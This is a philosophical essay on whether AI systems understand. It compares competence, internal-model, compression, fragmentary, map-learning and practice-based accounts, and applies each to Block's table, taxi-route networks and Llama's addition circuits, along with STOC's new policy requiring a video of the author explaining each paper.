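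Finding a proof is also different from checking one. A system that invents a code because the existing ones don't work has to choose steps toward a goal, unless it finds them by trial and error. In that respect OpenAI's model did something that Lean never does. The paper it wrote is less impressive. Moshkovitz found it "so horribly written that it’s impossible to read it without AI help", and complained that it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. Popper would say that it left out the problem situation. But bad writing is only weak evidence of poor understanding, since good mathematicians also write unreadable papers, and rewarding a model for correct proofs does little to make its proofs clear.

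Moshkovitz got further by questioning Astra, one of OpenAI's public models, which combined claims from all over the paper into a clear statement of what the new code's test guarantees. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. In November, The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) still described many AI proofs as too big for people to digest. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on how people understand software can help. In the 1980s he studied programmers who thought aloud as they maintained code. Maintenance is a good test of understanding because changing a program requires knowing what each part is for, much as a reader who understands Euclid's proof can see that subtracting 1 would also work.

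### A video with every paper

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now receives proofs that the people submitting them may not understand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without knowing the problem or the field. For the 2027 meeting, the organisers therefore require a 20- to 30-minute video with each paper, in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and how the proof overcomes the difficulties. They listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

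The paper must still contain every proof in full, and an author can't use the video to correct a mistake in it. But according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The organisers thus require that the paper be correct and, separately, that an author understand it. Authors may use AI to write the paper and prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk.

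Mancoridis and colleagues' argument supports that last condition. A clear explanation is good evidence that a person understands a proof, because people who don't understand a proof usually can't explain it. We can't assume the same of a model. The rule is weak because a person can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with questions. The organisers worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but nobody will question the authors until the conference.

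## Rival accounts of understanding applied to these systems

STOC's organisers ask for a correct proof and, separately, for an author who understands it. Some philosophers think that asking for understanding can only mean asking for more correct work, such as answers to new questions. Others think that understanding is a state of the author's mind that makes such answers likely, or a standing among other mathematicians. We can compare these accounts by applying them to three systems: Block's table, which holds a sensible reply to anything a judge could type in an hour; the networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan; and the neurons Llama 3.1 uses to add short numbers.

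### Understanding as competence

The American philosopher Robert Brandom says that understanding mathematics consists in mastering its inferences, so a student should practise making them rather than wait for some "inner light" to go on. The philosopher Philipp Koralus likewise thinks that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) quote both and disagree with them.

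The view is attractive because it leaves nothing mysterious. If a student can prove new theorems and find the gap in a bad proof, a teacher who says the student still doesn't understand has to explain what is missing and how anyone could detect it.

Bram van Dijk and colleagues proposed a pragmatic variant in 2023. We can't observe other people's minds, but we say they understand things because this helps us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work. On this view, we should also say that a language model understands something if that helps us predict what the model will do. Whether it helps may depend on who is making the prediction. A passenger on an ordinary trip could predict the shortest-path taxi network quite well by supposing that it knows Manhattan, but this wouldn't work for a passenger who meets a closed road.

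Block's table is the hardest case for both versions. It replies sensibly to everything within its one-hour limit, so its competence over that period is fully robust. On the pragmatic version, even someone who knows how the table works should credit it with understanding, because nobody could search all its branches and the easiest way to predict a reply is to ask what Aunt Bertha would say. A defender can accept this result and point out that nobody will ever build the table. She could also demand competence without a time limit, but Block argued that we can't define an unlimited capacity without referring to internal processes.

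Queloz and Beckmann object that two people with the same track record may differ in how they would handle new cases. This counts against equating understanding with a track record, but not against equating it with robust competence, which already covers new cases. Their example of Achilles is more effective. He wins battles reliably, mainly because he is strong and fast, so robust competence can come from something other than understanding. Brandom could reply that he means competence at drawing inferences, where strength and speed don't help. But that reply faces the problem of Block's table, which also gets its inferences right.

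The other two systems get graded answers, none of which depends on how the networks work. The random-walk taxi network copes with forced turns, so it counts as understanding Manhattan fairly well, while the shortest-path network hardly understands the city because forced turns defeat it. Llama counts as understanding the addition of numbers below 100 because it rarely gets such sums wrong.

### An internal model, and why anyone asks about it

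A novice driver may know that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools a fluid that circulates through the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block it, so he can work out which repair will help. Queloz and Beckmann think that only the mechanic has understanding, which they define as possessing "a structure-sensitive mental model that facilitates the prediction and compression of data" in a domain. A model is structure-sensitive if it preserves the relations between the parts of what it represents.

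They also ask why people need the word "understanding". We constantly have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from, but watching someone perform takes a long time and mostly covers routine cases. It is quicker to ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis or say what would change it. If good answers usually come from a good internal model, and a good internal model usually makes people competent, a short conversation can replace a long trial. On this account, we value understanding because it is a "proxy" for robust competence, though the two are not identical.

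The argument works less well for machines. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme perfectly and then failed to use it, so a good explanation is a much weaker sign of competence in a model than in a doctor. Queloz and Beckmann limit their claim about such signs to human agents. To find out whether a network has an internal model, researchers may have to train probes and intervene on its activity, which can take longer than testing its performance. In that case, the concept of understanding still picks out something real, but it no longer helps us identify competence quickly, which was supposed to explain why we have the concept.

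This account applies clearly to all three systems. Block's table has no model of anything its conversations are about. The random-walk network has a model of Manhattan's streets, while the shortest-path network represents direction well but little of the street layout. Llama has a model of addition for short numbers, which uses a few circles and a formula instead of a table with thousands of entries.

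### Compression without understanding

Suppose you have to report every hour whether it is raining, using one symbol for rain and another for dry weather. A day takes 24 symbols. You then discover that rain comes only with cold fronts, at most once a day, and always lasts six hours. You only need to send the hour when the rain began, or a signal that there was none. That makes 25 possible messages, and five symbols are enough because they allow 32. Over a hundred days you send 500 symbols instead of 2,400, plus whatever it takes to tell the receiver the rule once.

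A model *M* compresses data *D* in this sense if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*) < *L*(*D*),

where *L*(*M*) is the length of the model's description, *L*(*D*) is the length of the data written out in full, and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of what remains to be sent to someone who has the model. An outcome to which the model gave a probability of *p* takes about −log₂ *p* two-way symbols. This is the penalty used in training language models, measured in different units. A network that improves at predicting text therefore also improves at compressing it, if we leave out the size of the network itself.

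The mathematician Gregory Chaitin concluded that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann respond by comparing two ways of compressing the planetary positions that the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded over two decades. Kepler worked out his laws from these positions, while a stenographer could have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand. The shorthand exploits regularities in the notation, so it might work on other catalogues in the same notation. Only Kepler's laws, which exploit regularities in the motion of the planets, can be used to predict where Venus will be next week.

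The same applies to the program that makes a .zip file, which looks for repeated strings and gives common symbols short codes. Block's table can be compressed the same way. In its tree-shaped version, conversations that begin alike share a branch, so the programmers store each shared opening only once. This saves a lot of space but doesn't help the machine understand the conversations.

Making a model shorter can also make it harder to use. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". But "A or B" then becomes

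(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

Using only one logical symbol makes nearly everything one wants to say longer. It is important to the study of logic itself that one symbol is enough, but being limited to that symbol makes it harder to reason about the weather.

These examples refute Chaitin's slogan, but they also raise a problem for the definition. Queloz and Beckmann concede that the .zip program has expectations about which symbols come next. It therefore seems to have a structure-sensitive model of strings of symbols and, by the definition, to understand that domain. They could insist that the program has no *mental* model, but they would need to explain what makes a model mental without assuming that its owner understands. It would be more consistent to accept that the program understands a tiny bit about spelling. The question for a language model would then be which domain its model describes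 and how much of that domain it covers.

A finite memory favours fairly simple models. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the need to convince and teach others simplifies human understanding further, towards a few principles that can be explained in a conversation. They expect that systems trained only to predict will develop "opaque" understanding, which is accurate but too complicated to communicate. The random-walk network fits this description, because its map consists of thousands of overlapping patterns and nothing in its training rewarded it for making the map easy to explain.

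### Three kinds of understanding

The same two philosophers had earlier proposed that understanding comes in several kinds. In that earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three in language models:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did for English, Greek and a photograph.
- Factual understanding, which they call "state-of-the-world" understanding, connects different things, such as Marie Curie and physics. It includes keeping track of facts that change.
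- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact mechanism that produces them.

They also describe how a network could store a fact. In the simplest case, a large weight connects a unit that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge to a unit that stands for being in San Francisco. Whenever the first becomes active, so does the second. Real networks spread this connection over many units, so one layer can connect the bridge to its location, designer and opening year at once.

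This account fits the mixed evidence about language models, because the same model can show one kind of understanding in one answer and none in the next.

Block's table has none of the three kinds of understanding. "What is the orange bridge in San Francisco?" and "Name San Francisco's orange bridge" lead to different branches, connected only by the similar replies its programmers happened to write. The random-walk network has a limited form of the first two kinds, because it represents an intersection in much the same way however the taxi got there and keeps track of where the taxi is. There is less for it to understand in the third way, through principles, because Manhattan's streets don't follow from a few of them. Llama's method for short sums is a good example of principled understanding, and its ability to treat August as 8 suggests some conceptual understanding too.

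The three kinds of understanding are useful for describing what a system can do, but they don't rank systems. Beckmann and Queloz present them as a hierarchy with principles at the top, and that order is doubtful. The small network that adds on a 113-hour clock has a very compact method, but nothing suggests that it could tell which of two piles of apples is larger. A child who can count apples but has no method for large sums arguably understands numbers better.

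### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn focuses on degrees of understanding. On his account, a system understands a property of a domain if it contains an adequate model of the domain, the model tracks the property without memorising cases, stable conventions connect the model to the domain, and the system can use the model to make predictions. For Othello-GPT, one such convention is that each token stands for a square. A lookup table is the limiting case of no understanding, because its length grows with the number of cases rather than with the complexity of the pattern behind them.

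Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that deep networks often understand, but in pieces that are reliable only locally. He contrasts this with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few principles cover many cases. The difference affects how far success on one problem is evidence of success on another. If Llama computes 36 + 59 and 23 + 48 with the same circles, getting the first sum right is some reason to expect it to get the second right. If it had memorised each answer separately, the first success would give us almost no reason to expect the second. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" when evidence for one part gives no support to the others.

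Freeborn gives three reasons why fragments are common. A large network has many ways to fit its training data with separate pieces. Training improves the network through small changes, so it tends to find locally useful rules first. Once the error is low, the usual training objective does little to reorganise the pieces, so something else has to, as weight decay did in the network with the 113-hour clock.

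One of his examples is a study that found a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic in language models, but later experiments weakened it by finding a shared method for short sums in Llama. The hypothesis may still be right about larger numbers. It also fits the shortest-path taxi network, which finds good routes until it is forced to take a detour, but the random-walk network is much less fragmented.

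It is also hard to say which parts belong to the system that understands. Freeborn trained a small network on points in space to reproduce the surface of a ring, and the surface it learned had exactly one hole, although the training data included no description of holes. He concludes that the system understands this fact about the ring. But a separate program extracted the surface and worked out the number of holes. Freeborn counts that program as part of the system at one point and as the investigator's tool at another. If the program is only a tool, the network has learned a surface with one hole but lacks the ability to derive anything about holes, an ability his fourth condition requires.

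The hypothesis also needs to predict where a network will fail. Otherwise "fractured understanding" could describe any mixture of successes and failures, including a person's. Freeborn admits that much human understanding is tacit and piecemeal.

### Using a map and making one

All these accounts credit a system that uses a good model. Wu (*Map Users and Mapmakers*, 2026) asks what else that credit should include. Suppose two systems have the same accurate map of six places and search it in the same way. The search checks all the places one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to a place is always a shortest one. Anyone who knows this can credit both systems with correct answers about untested routes.

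Both systems then receive reports about a different network of paths between six places. The reports list which of the fifteen possible connections exist, which is all the information needed to make a new map. One system writes down the new map, but the other keeps its old one because it has no procedure for using the reports. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference, even if it had covered every pair of places.

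Wu also distinguishes between ways of learning. A system may be able to apply any rule it is given, yet be unable to work out the rule from examples. A system that can learn from examples may still be bad at choosing them. For example, Wu imagines one learner that asks about each of sixteen devices once, and another that asks about the same device sixteen times. A language model that plays a new game after reading the rules has learned something, but this doesn't show that it could have worked out the rules by watching.

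The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2023 that the work on Othello-GPT supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". He connected this, with qualifications, to understanding the world, and acknowledged that scientists have no agreed test for understanding. Wu accepts that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves. The experiments do not show that the trained network could learn another game from examples or remember it afterwards. The network and a training procedure that changed its weights together learned Othello from lists of moves, but that procedure is no longer running when the finished network plays.

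Wu doesn't accuse Ng of claiming more than this, so one could object that the distinction corrects a mistake nobody has made. Wu replies that even a correct claim should specify which abilities it covers. This is reasonable, particularly because "learned" can refer either to a past event or to an ability the system still has. Ng's conclusion also depends on generalizing from a small network trained on one game to language models, a step Wu's distinction doesn't address.

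A person can understand a place without being able to learn a new one. In 1999 the neuroscientists Edmond Teng and Larry Squire described a man with severe amnesia who could still work out routes around the area where he grew up, including detours when the usual streets were blocked. He had learned nothing about the neighbourhood where he lived at the time of the study. It would be strange to deny that he understood the layout of the area where he grew up. This is compatible with Wu's paper, which doesn't define understanding or make learning a condition of it.

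Under Wu's approach, the random-walk taxi network would count as using a map of Manhattan, but whether it could learn Boston from reports would remain open. Llama's addition neurons show that it can apply a method, but not that it could infer an unfamiliar operation from examples. If a judge typed the fifteen reports about a new map into Block's table, the table would then answer questions about the map correctly, because its programmers had planned for that conversation too. A system can therefore fake a test of learning in the same way as a test of knowledge. To exclude the table, one has to check that the system made a map and used it.

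### Understanding as a place in a practice

The last account denies that any internal model could be enough for understanding. *Asymmetric Communication* starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's case of someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. Nobody else can check the entries, and the writer can compare them only with how the sensation seems. There is no difference between using "S" correctly and seeming to, so "S" has no meaning. On this view, meaning requires a practice in which people can correct each other.

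The paper takes its account of that practice from Brandom. A person who says that a bridge is closed takes on commitments. She can't consistently advise someone to drive across it, and others may ask how she knows. Brandom uses the term "scorekeeping" for keeping track of what each person has committed themselves to, and with what right. A language model can produce the sentence about the bridge, but according to the paper, only people keep score and answer for the consequences.

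The paper discusses two researchers with opposite plans for building AI: Yann LeCun, who wants networks that learn to predict the physical world, and Ben Goertzel, who wants to combine networks with explicit symbols. Both assume that what current systems lack is a richer internal representation. The paper argues that even a better world model would be "a representation without a practice", and that people would still have to decide what counts as getting the world right.

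The argument is strongest on standards, since nobody could tell from the 113-hour network's circuit alone which answers were mistakes. But on this account, neither Block's table, nor either taxi network, nor Llama understands, because none of them can undertake a commitment. We therefore can't use the account to choose among them when a road is closed.

The paper states that no behaviour could meet its criterion for understanding, which concerns a system's position among others rather than its abilities. It leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position. If they did, a network could begin to understand arithmetic on the day a law came into force, without any change to its weights. Printed paper becomes money in the same way, so the idea is coherent, but it is much less plausible for understanding, which we normally expect to affect what someone can do.

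Both sides of this debate cite Brandom. Queloz and Beckmann cite him as identifying understanding with mastery, while *Asymmetric Communication* uses his work to deny that models take part in discourse. The two readings are compatible if mastery means mastery of a practice shared with other people. Anyone who cites Brandom in favour of machine understanding therefore needs more evidence than a high test score.

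### Disagreements about facts and about a word

The table sets out how the accounts would apply to the three systems, using the better of the two kinds of taxi network.

| Account | Block's table | Random-walk taxi network | Short sums in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understands, for an hour | Mostly understands | Understands |
| Internal model | Does not understand | Understands the street layout | Understands |
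| Kinds and degrees | No kind, zero degree | Concepts and facts | A principle |
| Using and making models | Uses no model | Uses a map; learning another is untested | Uses a method; learning another is a separate question |
| Shared practices | Does not understand | Does not understand | Does not understand |

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is verbal by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. If we forbid "understands", the dispute over Block's table largely disappears, because defenders of the competence view and of the internal-model view agree about what the machine would say and how it would find each reply. They still have to choose what to use the word for. If we only need good replies for an hour, we have no reason to care how the machine produces them, but we do if we want to know what will happen after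 that.

Other disagreements survive the test because they concern facts. Researchers can test whether Llama adds numbers in the high hundreds by a shared method, as principled understanding would require, or by separate rules, as Freeborn's hypothesis suggests. They can also test whether networks that use a model well tend to learn new ones well, which Wu leaves open. To check Queloz and Beckmann's claim about teaching, they could train networks to explain a task to others and see whether their internal methods become simpler. The 113-hour network developed a compact method without an audience, but weight decay pushed it toward simplicity.

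The dispute about shared practices is partly about the word "understands". Supporters of internal models can accept that Llama can't be held to a promise, and the argument in *Asymmetric Communication* is compatible with the finding that Llama uses circular representations of numbers to add. The two sides would still disagree about whether a state inside a network could be *about* a bridge, and be mistaken about it, if nobody ever judged the network's output. Neither probing the network nor defining "understands" will settle this. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that selection during training can be enough, while *Asymmetric Communication* says that only a practice can supply a standard of correctness.

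### Which accounts need a surface

The competence view doesn't require the contrast between surface statistics and a deeper model. It requires only that competence survive new conditions, whatever mechanism produces it. The pragmatic variant doesn't require the contrast either. In Wu's argument, both systems have the same accurate map from the start, so the difference between them can't be one of depth. On the practice account, a deeper model is just a more elaborate thing for people to interpret.

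Queloz and Beckmann need the contrast to separate Kepler from the stenographer, and Freeborn needs it to separate a unified model from a patchwork. Both replace the two-way choice with a scale, but their scales measure different things. For Queloz and Beckmann, a model is superficial if it captures the notation instead of the domain, while for Freeborn it is shallow if its pieces don't extend beyond the cases it was trained on.

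What a network's model describes is a separate matter from how unified the model is. Many of Othello-GPT's rules cover only a few squares, so they form something of a patchwork, but they are rules about discs on a board and not just about which move names follow which. A network with a compact and general grasp of English grammar would have a unified model, but of sentences rather than the things they describe. Calling either network "superficial" would leave unclear whether the complaint was about what its model describes or how well the model's parts fit together.
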